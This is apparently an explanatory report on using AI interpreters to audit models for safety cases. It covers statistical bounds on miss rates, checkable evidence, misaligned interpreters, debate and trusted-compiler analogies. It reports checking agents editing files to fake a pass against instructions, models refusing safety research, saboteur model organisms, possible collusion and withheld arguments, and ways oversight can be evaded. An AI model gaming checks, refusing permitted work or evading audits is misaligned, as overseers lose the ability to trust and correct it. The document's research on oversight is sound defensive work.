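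AuditBench is also easier than a real audit because the investigator knows that there is a hidden behaviour and may make ten guesses. The investigator never has to decide whether a model is sound, and an absence claim depends on that decision. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe a blind test at Anthropic of two benign models and three that they had trained to sabotage the company openly. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations and wrote reports. One researcher then had two hours to judge the models, and he identified all five correctly.

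The agent's reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had correctly flagged nearly all the conversations that contained sabotage, but it lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring conversations. This audit examined behaviour, not internals, but an interpreter that summarises a million feature labels could also lose an important one, even if every label is right. Reviewers of a safety case could therefore ask for the highest-scoring items as well as the summary.

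### How much a perfect score would prove

No interpreter in these studies came close to a perfect score, but it is useful to know what one would show. The earlier calculation, in which it took 299 successful tests to support a miss rate of 1%, also works in reverse. After a perfect score in *n* independent trials, the highest miss rate *m* that remains plausible at 95% confidence is given by:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

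With no misses in 60 trials, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 4.9%. A single miss raises it to about 7.7%. When there are no misses, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so bringing it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. Reaching 0.026%, the miss rate in the earlier million-feature example, would take roughly 11,700. Catching three saboteurs out of three leaves any miss rate up to 63% plausible.

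The formula requires independent trials, and it is easy to count too many. If an interpreter identified the hidden behaviour in every AuditBench run with one set of tools, it would have 896 successes, from 16 runs on each of 56 models, but those models have only 14 behaviours between them.

| What counts as a trial | Number of trials | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each run | 896 | 0.33% |
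| Each model | 56 | 5.2% |
| Each behaviour | 14 | 19% |

Counting runs is clearly wrong, because an interpreter that finds a flaw once is likely to find it again in the same model. Counting models would be right only if success on one model were independent of success on another with the same behaviour. The safest choice is to count behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues also used models with six of the 14 behaviours to develop their tools. A strict reviewer would leave those six out, and a perfect score on the other eight would support a bound of only 31%.

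Even with independent trials, the bound applies only to flaws like the planted ones. The trials are a sample, and a sample is evidence about the population it came from. Developers choose which flaws to plant and how to plant them, whereas the flaws that matter in a safety case arise in some other way. If a share *q* of real flaws is unlike anything in the tests, the overall miss rate is

m = (1 − q) × m₁ + q × m₂

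where *m*₁ is the miss rate for flaws like the planted ones and *m*₂ is the miss rate for the others. Sixty perfect trials show that *m*₁ is probably below 4.9%, but they put no limit on *m*₂. If 20% of real flaws are of the untested kind, the overall miss rate could be as high as 24%. After 3,000 perfect trials it could still be 20%. Nobody knows the value of *q* for frontier models.

There is reason to think that the difference between planted flaws and those that arise in ordinary training is not small. Developers usually plant a flaw by briefly training a finished model on one narrow behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this changes a small part of the model's representations in an easily interpreted way, whereas a flaw that develops over all of training may be more spread out. The gap between the easiest and hardest groups in AuditBench also suggests that results depend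 heavily on how a flaw was planted.

Once a developer has a few dozen successful trials on one kind of flaw, testing new kinds is therefore more useful than repeating the same one. People who did not build the interpreter should choose some of the new kinds, and the developer should keep those out of its own experiments until the final test. The bound also assumes that the interpreter works as well in the real search as in the tests, which could be false if it deliberately misleads people. The bound applies only to the version of the interpreter that was tested.

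Developers could also test interpreters on natural flaws by keeping old versions of models in which somebody later discovered a problem. They could then check whether an interpreter finds the problem without being told about it. These flaws would resemble the ones that matter more closely than planted flaws do, but they would still be a biased sample, because they include only flaws that people found by other means.

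## Asking the interpreter for evidence that people can check

Tests with known answers show how reliable an interpreter is on average, but a safety case depends on particular findings. For some of these findings, reviewers can ask the interpreter for an evidence artifact, which is something others can check without trusting the interpreter, such as a proof or an experiment they can rerun. If the check is good enough, the interpreter's error rate elsewhere matters much less.

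### Certifying algorithms and proof-carrying code

Computer scientists already use this approach with programs that may contain bugs. A certifying algorithm returns a witness along with its answer, and a much simpler program, the checker, confirms that the witness proves the answer. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) explains the idea with a graph problem that is easier to picture as a party. A host wants to divide the guests between two tables so that nobody sits with someone they have quarrelled with.

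If this is possible, the program returns a seating plan, and the checker confirms that the two people in each quarrel are at different tables. If it is impossible, the program returns a ring with an odd number of guests, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. Guests around the ring would have to alternate between the tables, so the last would end up at the same table as the first, and those two have quarrelled. The host can follow this argument without knowing how the program found the ring. If the checker rejects the witness, the host discards the answer.

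McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms. They insist that users also be able to understand why a valid witness proves the answer. Checkers are often short enough for researchers to prove them correct. In *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification*, Rizkallah reports doing this for checkers from LEDA, a library of algorithms.

Proof-carrying code applies the idea to programs from untrusted suppliers. Necula and Lee, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, set out a procedure that works roughly like this:

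1. The owner of a computer publishes a safety policy, for example about which parts of memory a program may read.
2. The supplier sends a program together with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The owner's computer works out from the program what has to be proved, and checks that the proof establishes it.
4. If the proof is valid, the program runs at full speed with no further monitoring.

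Necula points out in *Proof-Carrying Code* that the check is quick and needs no outside authority. The third step stops a supplier from attaching a valid proof of an easier statement. Reviewers of a safety case need a similar precaution, so they should decide for themselves what an interpreter's finding has to establish.

### Five kinds of evidence artifact

An AI interpreter could supply at least five kinds of artifact, listed here from strongest to weakest.

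| Artifact | What a checker does | What it establishes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Runs a trusted program on the proof and the model's weights | The stated property, for all the inputs it covers | Low for tiny models, but nobody can yet produce useful proofs about whole large ones |
| Prediction registered before an intervention | Carries out the intervention and compares the result with a pass mark | The finding predicts something the interpreter could not adjust afterwards | Thousands of model responses and some staff time |
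| Rerunnable experiment | Reads the code and runs it on the data | The reported result is real, though the interpreter may have selected it | Around two hours for a person |
| Full record of experiments | Compares the report with the record and reruns a sample | How many attempts lie behind the reported result | Grows with the length of the investigation |
| Written explanation | Reads it | The account is coherent | Minutes |

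A full record ranks low because it proves little about the model by itself, but it makes the other artifacts more convincing.

### Formal proofs about a model

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) showed how understanding a model can lead to a proof about it. They trained 151 small transformers to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights. They aimed to prove that a model's accuracy is at least some figure *b*.

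The simplest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs (about 16.8 million). Gross and colleagues found a shorter one by working out how the models do the task. The attention head attends far more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to, and the order of the numbers hardly matters. They could then prove that if a model is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the sequences that combine them. Their shortest proofs use more of this understanding and skip more of the calculation.

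| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy, average | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 99.92% | About 140 trillion |
| Simpler sequences only | 95.3% | About 34 million |
| Shorter proof using more of the explanation | 70.2% | About 2 million |

The models are just as accurate in the last row as in the first. The guaranteed accuracy is lower because the proof has to cover the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of a model at once, the proof had to cover the case where all the small errors add up in the worst possible way, and the resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. Some of their proofs could only guarantee an accuracy of less than 0.001%.

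A proof of this kind also tests the explanation behind it. More faithful explanations gave better guarantees for proofs of the same length, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applied it to small networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. The paper's verifier takes a network's weights and an explanation, and returns a guaranteed accuracy. A bad explanation can lower the guarantee but can never make it false. With the paper's own explanation, the verifier ran three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Two earlier groups had published different explanations of such networks, and neither gave a useful guarantee.

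This is how a reviewer would like to treat an AI interpreter, but the method doesn't yet work on large models. Researchers had to write these proofs by hand for each kind of model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate them from a crosscoder, a dictionary of features shared by all the layers of a model. The proof limits the error at each layer using the error at the layer before:

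error at layer *l* ≤ *K* × error at layer *l* − 1 + new error at layer *l*

*K* is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If each layer could triple an error, an error of 0.01 could grow to about 590 after ten layers. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the method gave informative limits within single layers but none for the whole model.

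Other researchers prove narrower statements. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to prove that a proposed circuit's output stays close to the model's for every input in a region. They did this for small vision models, and circuits that researchers had found by sampling inputs failed after even tiny changes to the input. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, give similar guarantees about attention, such as which words stay among those a model attends to most when the input changes slightly.

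In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) study how far a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can drift from the real activations when words are replaced with synonyms. In GPT-2, the possible drift grew so large in later layers that they doubt the features mean much. Retraining the autoencoder for one layer cut the proven limit on this drift by about 90%, but they could still prove that only two or three of the 20 strongest features would survive the substitutions. Some of the instability may come from the model itself, since replacing a single word changed its next-word prediction 21% of the time.

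All these proofs also need an exact definition of the property being proved, which exists for "names the largest number" but not for "does not deceive users". For most safety claims, an experiment is therefore the best evidence an interpreter can currently offer.

### From a claim about deception to a test

Suppose an AI interpreter reports that a certain feature drives deception in a model that works as a sales assistant. Reviewers could turn this into a test with five parts:

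- Prediction: the model will lie much less often about defects in products when the feature is off.
- Cases: after receiving the claim, reviewers write 200 new conversations in which a customer asks about a defect that the model's instructions mention. An answer that denies the defect counts as a lie.
- Ablation: they run the conversations with the feature switched off.
- Control: they repeat this with each of 19 other features, chosen at random from those that are about equally active.
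- Pass mark: lies fall by at least 30 percentage points and by more than with any control, while accuracy on ordinary questions falls by no more than two points.

The whole test takes 4,200 conversations, plus the ordinary questions. The results might look like this:

| | Lies | Ordinary questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing switched off | 60% | 90% |
| The feature switched off | 24% | 89% |
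| Each control switched off | 52–61% | 88–90% |

The finding passes. The controls matter because switching off any very active feature may disrupt a model. If this feature were no more relevant to lying than the controls, it would have only a 1 in 20 chance of having the largest effect of the 20. The results on ordinary questions rule out that the model lies less because it can no longer answer properly. Reviewers fixed the pass mark in advance, so nobody could have called a fall of 12 points a success afterwards.

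The test shows that the feature contributes to these lies, but the label "deception" could still be wrong. Perhaps the feature represents sales talk, and the model admits to defects once it stops trying to sell. Reviewers could check this by testing a second prediction, about conversations in which the model lies without selling anything, for example to hide its own mistake. If switching off the feature makes no difference there, a monitor that relies on it would miss those lies.

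HyVE, the agent that Khan and colleagues built, writes a plan before each test that states the prediction, the intervention and which results would support or refute the hypothesis. It then runs the test and judges the result itself. For a safety case, reviewers should keep the plan but run the final test themselves, on cases the interpreter has not seen.

### Checking findings against their code and data

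Rerunning experiments often reveals problems that are not visible in the written report. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, a system of AI agents that checks interpretability research by running its code. The agents check whether the results support the claims, try to reproduce the results without seeing the report, and test whether the findings hold for new models or data.

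Bai and colleagues tried MechEvalAgent on 30 projects. AI agents had tried to replicate published research in ten of them and had investigated open questions in another ten, and people had done the remaining ten. More than 90% of the projects had at least one problem with reproducibility. Human experts found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 that the experts had missed. It agreed with the experts on more than 80% of the checks, compared with about 45% for versions that could not run the code. The experts took 2.2 hours per project on average, while MechEvalAgent usually took less than an hour. However, only one expert reviewed each project, and all three experts were among the paper's authors.

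In one project, ablating the circuit that supposedly explained a behaviour had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random parts of the model. A control like the one in the sales example would have revealed this. In another, an AI agent concluded that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, although its circuit had scored −4.2% on a measure of how much of the model's performance the circuit preserved. A third agent calculated a score of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. The score on the full data was 0.72. Using fewer examples made the result look worse, so the agent was probably not trying to mislead anyone, but a reader would still have had the wrong figure.

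In early runs, the checking agents themselves sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to. Bai and colleagues then restricted access to the files and tracked changes. An agent like this is much less trustworthy than the short checker for a seating plan. Developers can reduce the problem by giving the agent read-only copies of the files and using ordinary software to compare the results with the pass mark.

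Rerunning an experiment also can't show how many others the interpreter tried. If each of 50 independent tests has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If the interpreter reports only a test that passed by luck, rerunning its code can still reproduce the result. Reviewers therefore need a full record of the experiments, made by software that the interpreter cannot edit, so that they don't have to rely on the interpreter's own account. An agent can make thousands of tool calls, so reviewers would probably use software to count the attempts. Repeating the reported test on new cases also helps, since a lucky result is unlikely to occur twice.

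### Why absence claims are harder to check

These artifacts suit presence claims better than absence claims. The same imbalance occurs in model checking, a way of testing whether a program always has some property. If the check fails, most model checkers produce a counterexample that anyone can replay on the program, but if it succeeds, they produce nothing comparable. *Certifying Model Checkers* (2001) shows that, with some extra effort, a model checker can also produce a proof that the property holds. To prove an absence claim, an AI interpreter would usually need a proof about the whole model, which nobody can yet provide for a large one.

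A short piece of evidence can sometimes prove that something is absent. For example, a simple argument shows that the ring of guests rules out every possible seating plan. Nobody knows of anything inside a language model that would rule out a disposition to deceive in the same way.

An interpreter's findings are harder to check when they rest on random sampling. Mehlhorn notes in the slides *Certifying Algorithms* that Monte Carlo algorithms, which make random choices and accept some chance of a wrong answer, have no certifying counterpart. If an interpreter examines a random sample of a model's activity and finds nothing, it can prove that it took the sample but not that the sample was representative.

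Experiments can still refute an absence claim. In the sales example, the model lied in 24% of conversations even with the feature switched off. If the interpreter had claimed that nothing else in the model causes such lies, this result would have refuted the claim. If the lies had stopped completely, the claim could still have been false, because something else might cause lies in other situations.

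### When a wrong explanation passes

Reviewers also have to choose a check that a wrong explanation would fail. For example, checking whether a dictionary's strongest features stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence is not enough on its own. Ladner and Althoff point out that a dictionary that always shows the same harmless features would score perfectly, whatever the model was doing, so they also measure how closely the dictionary matches the model's activations.

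Even perfect agreement with the model may not settle which explanation is right. Hadad and colleagues describe a toy network that receives two bits, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and always outputs *x*₂. One of its parts computes *x*₂ directly. Two others compute *x*₁ and *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂, where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1. Combining these two also gives the right output:

*x*₁ ⊕ (*x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂) = *x*₂

The first part alone is a circuit that matches the network's output on every input, and so are the other two parts together, so comparing outputs cannot show which circuit is the better explanation. Reviewers would have to intervene inside the network, or accept that it contains more than one route to the same answer. A developer who switched off only one route to a harmful behaviour might leave the other intact.

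### The case for automatic verification

If people didn't have to judge the results, developers could train AI systems to do better interpretability research by rewarding them for methods that work. One AI system would propose a method for analysing a model. A second would then answer questions that the first had never seen, such as how well the model could do a task with the best possible prompt. It would answer with and without the method, and the reward would depend on how much accuracy the method added and how much computation it saved. Developers could find the right answers by brute force, in this case by trying many prompts, so they would not have to decide whether the method's explanations were convincing.

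This kind of scoring can at least expose methods that don't help. Karvonen and colleagues built a similar pipeline and found that three tools for reading activations didn't help. They didn't need to debate the quality of the tools' descriptions to reach that result.

The approach works less well for the questions that matter most in a safety case. To reward a method for finding situations in which a model behaves badly, someone has to decide what counts as bad behaviour. If another AI system decides, training will also reward methods that exploit that system's mistakes. Developers could avoid this by using only questions with clear answers, but a method that predicts the effect of prompts may fail to find a disposition to sabotage. Such a method might also rely on statistical shortcuts, without describing how the model works.

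A verifier like the one Wu and colleagues built would be safer to train against, because no explanation can make it return a false guarantee. On a large model, however, good and bad explanations would currently all get a useless guarantee, so the AI system would have nothing to learn from. Single layers are more promising. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports training crosscoders with a penalty based on one of the error terms in the proof. The penalty raised the strongest feature's average share of the input to each neuron from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss in reconstruction. The proof provided an automatic way to train a dictionary that is easier to reason about, although it did not check what any of the features mean.

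## What to do when the interpreter itself may be misaligned

Language models can write misleading labels, so a misaligned interpreter could mislead people on purpose as well as by mistake. A reviewer who doubts that the subject model is aligned has some reason to doubt the interpreter too, especially if the same company trained both in similar ways. The developer could have a second interpreter examine the first, but would then need evidence that the second can be trusted, and the same would be true of a third used to check the second.

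Anthropic warns that labelling the subtlest features might require a labeller strong enough to undermine oversight, "creating an infinite regress". Such a labeller could help get an unsafe model deployed, possibly a version of itself. Anthropic's interpretability sketch uses a weak labeller to prevent this regress.

Researchers already accept a mild form of the problem when they have one model both write and grade labels. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) calls this common practice and defends it by arguing that checking a label is usually easier than writing one, and that separate calls keep the first answer from influencing the second. *DECODE* (2026) acknowledges that a model may favour its own labels, and tries to limit this by giving the grader classification tasks instead of asking how good a label is. These precautions help less against misalignment than against bias, because both calls go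 to a model with the same goals.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

Programmers have faced a similar regress with compilers. They often write a compiler in the language it compiles, and build each new version with the previous one. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained how to hide malicious code in this process:

1. He changes the compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a secret password that lets him in as any user.
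2. He adds a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles a compiler, it inserts both changes.
3. He compiles this source once, installs the result, and deletes both changes from the source.

Anyone who now reads the source of the compiler or the login program will find nothing wrong, but every new compiler built with the installed one will contain both changes. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people who use untrusted code. He could have used any other program that handles programs instead of the compiler, and malicious code would be harder to detect in a lower-level one.

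David Wheeler's reply was a test called diverse double-compiling, which he proved correct under stated assumptions in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009). In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler is supposed to have compiled itself, the test works like this:

1. A different, trusted compiler compiles the suspect compiler's source. The resulting program contains different machine code from the suspect, but it should behave as the source specifies.
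2. That program compiles the same source again.
3. The tester compares the second result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

The two files should be identical if the suspect compiler matches its source, but they will differ if it contains Thompson's changes. Wheeler tried the test on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and widely used in industry, and a small compiler that somebody had deliberately corrupted.

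The regress stops because Wheeler requires justified confidence only that the trusted compiler contains nothing that would affect this test. The compiler can be slow or lack most features. It can even be secret, which would make it very hard for an attacker to prepare for. An AI developer could copy much of this by keeping an interpreter from a different line of models, using it only for checks, and not publishing anything about it.

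Wheeler's exact comparison does not carry over to AI interpreters, because two honest interpreters may describe the same feature in different words. A difference between their reports is therefore not a sign of sabotage. Wheeler's test also shows only that a compiler matches its source code, which people still have to read. A language model has no source code that sets out what it will do, so an exact match between two copies of its weights would not show what its goals are.

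AI developers therefore need other ways to stop the regress. The four main candidates each depend on an assumption that could be false.

| Approach | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Use an interpreter too weak to deceive | A model can be strong enough to interpret the subject model and still too weak to deceive its developer |
| Ask for evidence artifacts | People can check what matters without relying on the interpreter or on anything it could have altered |
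| Set interpreters against each other in debate | Honest arguments win, and neither debater holds back |
| Build trust in stages | The first model is trustworthy, and each model can reliably assess a slightly stronger one |

### Using a weaker interpreter

Most evidence on AI labelling comes from strong models that study weaker ones, as when GPT-4 labelled the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Anthropic's sketch needs weaker models to study stronger ones. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained several models to describe the internals of Llama-3.1-8B. They scored descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features by their similarity to reference labels. Full activations have no reference labels, so they scored those descriptions by how well they predicted where the model's activations would be high. Both scores are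 out of 100.

| Model that wrote the descriptions | Features | Full activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, a close relative | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger relative | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another company | 70.3 | 21.1 |

Similarity to the subject model mattered more than size. This is partly because activations from an 8B model don't fit into a 70B model, so Li and colleagues had to train a layer to translate between them. When they didn't prepare this layer in advance, the larger model scored only 63.9 and 12.6. Better translation might close more of the gap. But *Introspective Coupling* (2026) also finds that a model explains its own behaviour better than an outside explainer does, so poor translation may not explain the whole gap.

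These results are mildly encouraging for weak interpreters, since a small relative of the subject model might do better than its size suggests. But every model in the table is at least as large as the subject, so the experiment doesn't show how much a weaker model would miss. The results also reveal a trade-off, because the best interpreter of a model may be a copy of it, and a copy of a misaligned model will also be misaligned.

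*Semantic Regexes* adds a little evidence that a cheaper model may be good enough for comparing labelling methods. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with the more capable GPT-4o, as both labeller and grader, did not change which methods came out ahead. But the rankings could stay the same even if both models misunderstood the same subtle features.

A developer also has to show that the interpreter is too weak to deceive. In Anthropic's sketch, the evidence is that the labeller triggered none of the sabotage tests, but a model that deliberately underperformed would not trigger them either. This is less of a worry with a model far behind the current ones. In its control-based sketch, Anthropic suggests something like Claude 3 as a trusted monitor. But an old interpreter falls further behind the newest subject model with each release.

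Developers make similar arguments about their newest models, but those arguments are getting harder to defend. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 claims that the model cannot undermine its own alignment assessment, partly because it is not reliable enough on complex tasks. That reason will disappear as models improve. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, which discusses an earlier pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Bowman (2025) says that models can already "do a lot of quite scary things" when nobody monitors them.

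Anthropic suggests that weaker models could do part of the labelling. If a weak model labelled 98% of a million features and marked the other 20,000 as unclear, people could examine those in about 1,700 hours at five minutes each. The weak model would have to flag the features it can't interpret, though, and it may mistake a subtle feature for an ordinary one. Developers could test this with model organisms by counting how many of the concerning features the weak model marks as unclear.

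### Asking for evidence artifacts

If reviewers can rerun an experiment on new cases, it matters much less whether the interpreter is misaligned. But a misaligned interpreter can leave a feature out of its report, and reviewers then have nothing to check for that feature.

Thompson's lecture suggests another weakness, which is that an experiment is only as trustworthy as the software that runs it. AI systems now write some of that software. According to the forum post *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 discloses that staff under time pressure used the model to debug the infrastructure for its own evaluations. The card acknowledges the risk that a misaligned model could influence the system that measures it. That doesn't mean it happened, and the card also describes many other tests of the model. But a reviewer who reruns an experiment with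 the developer's code would reproduce any error the model had put in it.

The best remedy is close to Wheeler's. A second team, using code that neither the subject model nor the interpreter has touched, could extract the same activations and repeat the same interventions. Unlike labels, these results are numbers, so the second team's results should match the originals except for small rounding differences.

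### Setting interpreters against each other

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge decides who wins. The hope is that people can judge arguments about questions they could not answer themselves. For example, an interpreter might claim that a feature is harmless, and its opponent would be rewarded for finding text or an experiment that shows otherwise.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out what a developer would have to show. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it by producing false results. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection, which the company resets after each run. The sketch makes four main claims:

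1. Training has taught the agent to debate well, to the point where neither side could gain much by changing its strategy.
2. An agent that debates this well is wrong in only a small share of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps its error rate below a limit, ε.
4. At that error rate, the agent cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The second claim could fail because of obfuscated arguments, which are arguments with a flaw that neither debater can find with a realistic amount of computing. For example, an interpreter might defend a wrong conclusion with an account of thousands of interacting features, and its opponent might suspect an error but be unable to find it. Buhl and colleagues favour a form of debate in which one side breaks its answer into subclaims and the other gives each a probability. They believe this avoids the problem, but it gives no answer when small changes in the probabilities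 would change the result.

The first claim is harder to support, because debaters might withhold good arguments that they don't want people to discover. Two copies of a misaligned interpreter might both keep quiet about the same feature. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out, and they strongly expect that this will require new techniques for examining the models' internals. A developer who used debate to justify trusting an interpreter might then need a trustworthy interpreter to justify the debate. Some of their ideas could avoid this circle. For instance, the developer could keep one debater fixed and train the other to beat it. If the fixed debater's rewards hardly fall, its opponent had probably been withholding few good arguments.

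The judge also has to be trusted. People cannot judge every debate during training, so the sketch uses a model that imitates human judges, and this model might collude with the debaters. Buhl and colleagues propose to show that it is incapable of colluding, which is the same argument made for weak interpreters. The argument may be easier to make for the judge, if judging one small step of a debater's argument takes less skill than interpreting a model.

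The fourth claim is the least suited to interpretability. The sketch assumes that every error does as much damage as possible, and argues that sabotage would still take more errors than the agent can make in one run. If the agent takes *n* actions and sabotage needs *Z* bad ones, the expected number of errors has to be well below *Z*:

n × ε < Z

If an AI takes 1,000 actions with an error rate of 0.5%, we would expect five errors. If producing a convincing false paper takes 50 errors, the company is fairly safe. But an interpreter that labels a million features with an error rate of only 0.1% could make 1,000 errors, and three wrong labels are enough to hide a plan that activates three concerning features. The developer would need a far lower error rate, or would have to treat the interpreter's finding as one safeguard among several.

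Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is not strong with current techniques. In the experiments they cite, debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but so far not when the debaters had little or no extra information. Interpreters are in the first, more favourable situation because they have run experiments that the judge has not seen. Debate may also be useful long before it can support a safety case, because a debater that finds a counterexample gives people something to check.

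### Building trust in stages

A developer could also start with a model that people can assess fairly well, use it to help assess a slightly stronger one, and continue from there. Buhl and colleagues similarly suggest, as a possibility that needs more work, that early systems could do alignment research that makes later and more dangerous systems safe. Developers would use the early systems under careful conditions where a few errors would do little harm.

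Errors can accumulate along such a chain. Suppose each stage has a 2% chance of approving a misaligned model. Over ten stages, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. A misaligned model that passes then assesses the next one, so the process may not correct itself. Thompson's changes survived in the same way after he had deleted them from the source. If the model also writes training data or code for its successor, people might find no trace of the problem in the records of later stages.

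Wheeler considers a similar plan for compilers, in which programmers always build new versions with one trusted compiler. He objects that attackers would then target the trusted compiler, so programmers would have to protect it perfectly and forever. If they use it as a separate check instead, an attacker has to corrupt two compilers. By the same reasoning, an AI developer should add an assessment from outside the chain at every stage, perhaps by people or by another company's model. If that assessment caught half of the misaligned models that the chain would have approved, the chance of a failure over ten stages would fall to about 10%. It would catch fewer if it shared the chain's blind spots.

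Each stage also needs evidence that the model will do safety work honestly. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) looked for such evidence in four models: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company, with tasks such as summarising experiments or choosing a monitor for real traffic. The researchers varied the purpose of the work, whether a user was present, and whether the work would change the assistant itself or another model.

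They found no sabotage. An AI grader flagged some transcripts, but all those that people reviewed were false alarms. The early Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help, for instance with research meant to reduce models' autonomy. Refusal is much safer than sabotage because people can see it. But an interpreter that refused to label certain features would leave gaps, possibly among the features that matter most.

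Souly and colleagues admit that they might not catch a model that sabotages research only when it is confident of getting away with it. When allowed to reason first, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases, and the early Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. The assessment also relied on a model that might itself be misaligned, because Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models under assessment, ran the scenarios.

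A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters less if the test uses the same tasks as real work, because, as Souly and colleagues point out, the model should then be equally suspicious in both. This is difficult to arrange for a research assistant but may be easier for an interpreter that labels features, since it repeats the same short task. A developer could mix features whose meaning people have already established into the ordinary work, including some that a misaligned interpreter would try to hide, and leave out the name of the subject model. An interpreter that couldn't tell which labels people would check would risk exposure each time it wrote a misleading one. The developer would need many such features and would have to keep them out of the interpreter's training data.

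## Whether several interpreters are safer than one

A second interpreter could catch features that the first one misses by mistake or deliberately leaves out. A developer can multiply the two interpreters' miss rates only if they fail independently. In that case, two interpreters that each miss 5% of the concerning features would both miss only 0.25%. Interpreters that find the same features difficult will miss the same ones more often than chance would predict, which is called correlated failure. Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s, when they tried to make programs more reliable by writing several versions of each one.

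### N-version programming

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, without talking to each other, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. A computer runs all the versions on each input and takes the majority answer. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail on about three inputs in a million. Airbus used two programs to control the slats and flaps of the A310, and Swedish State Railways used two for signals around Gothenburg, where the lights turned red if the programs disagreed. The method was expensive, but language models now write programs cheaply. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with it again.

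In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such failures are independent. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases, which differed between programs so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already passed several million tests.

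The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 126. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. One program from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together on 325 inputs, when about two would have been expected by chance.

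About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Some considered only one of the two ways an angle can show that three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson also found that programs could fail together from seemingly unrelated faults. Two interpreters might likewise miss the same feature for different reasons, so a developer who compares only the causes of their mistakes could overlook the correlation.

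### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several of his former students rejected these results. They objected that the programs came from a class project with little testing and that the short specification left little room for different designs. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and they pointed to a later UCLA experiment, in which identical faults were rare.

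In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that their programs failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. The later UCLA experiment counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided. A NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently, using 20 programs developed by a method close to UCLA's. This is one side's account, but the point about counting faults seems right, because a voter compares only the programs' outputs.

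Knight and Leveson concluded only that the versions of this particular program did not fail independently. They never claimed that several versions are no better than one. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report in *Modelling software design diversity* that, in Knight and Leveson's data, groups of three programs with a majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, but some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs. A developer therefore can't assume that a particular pair of interpreters will do as well as the average pair.

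### Why separate work does not produce independent errors

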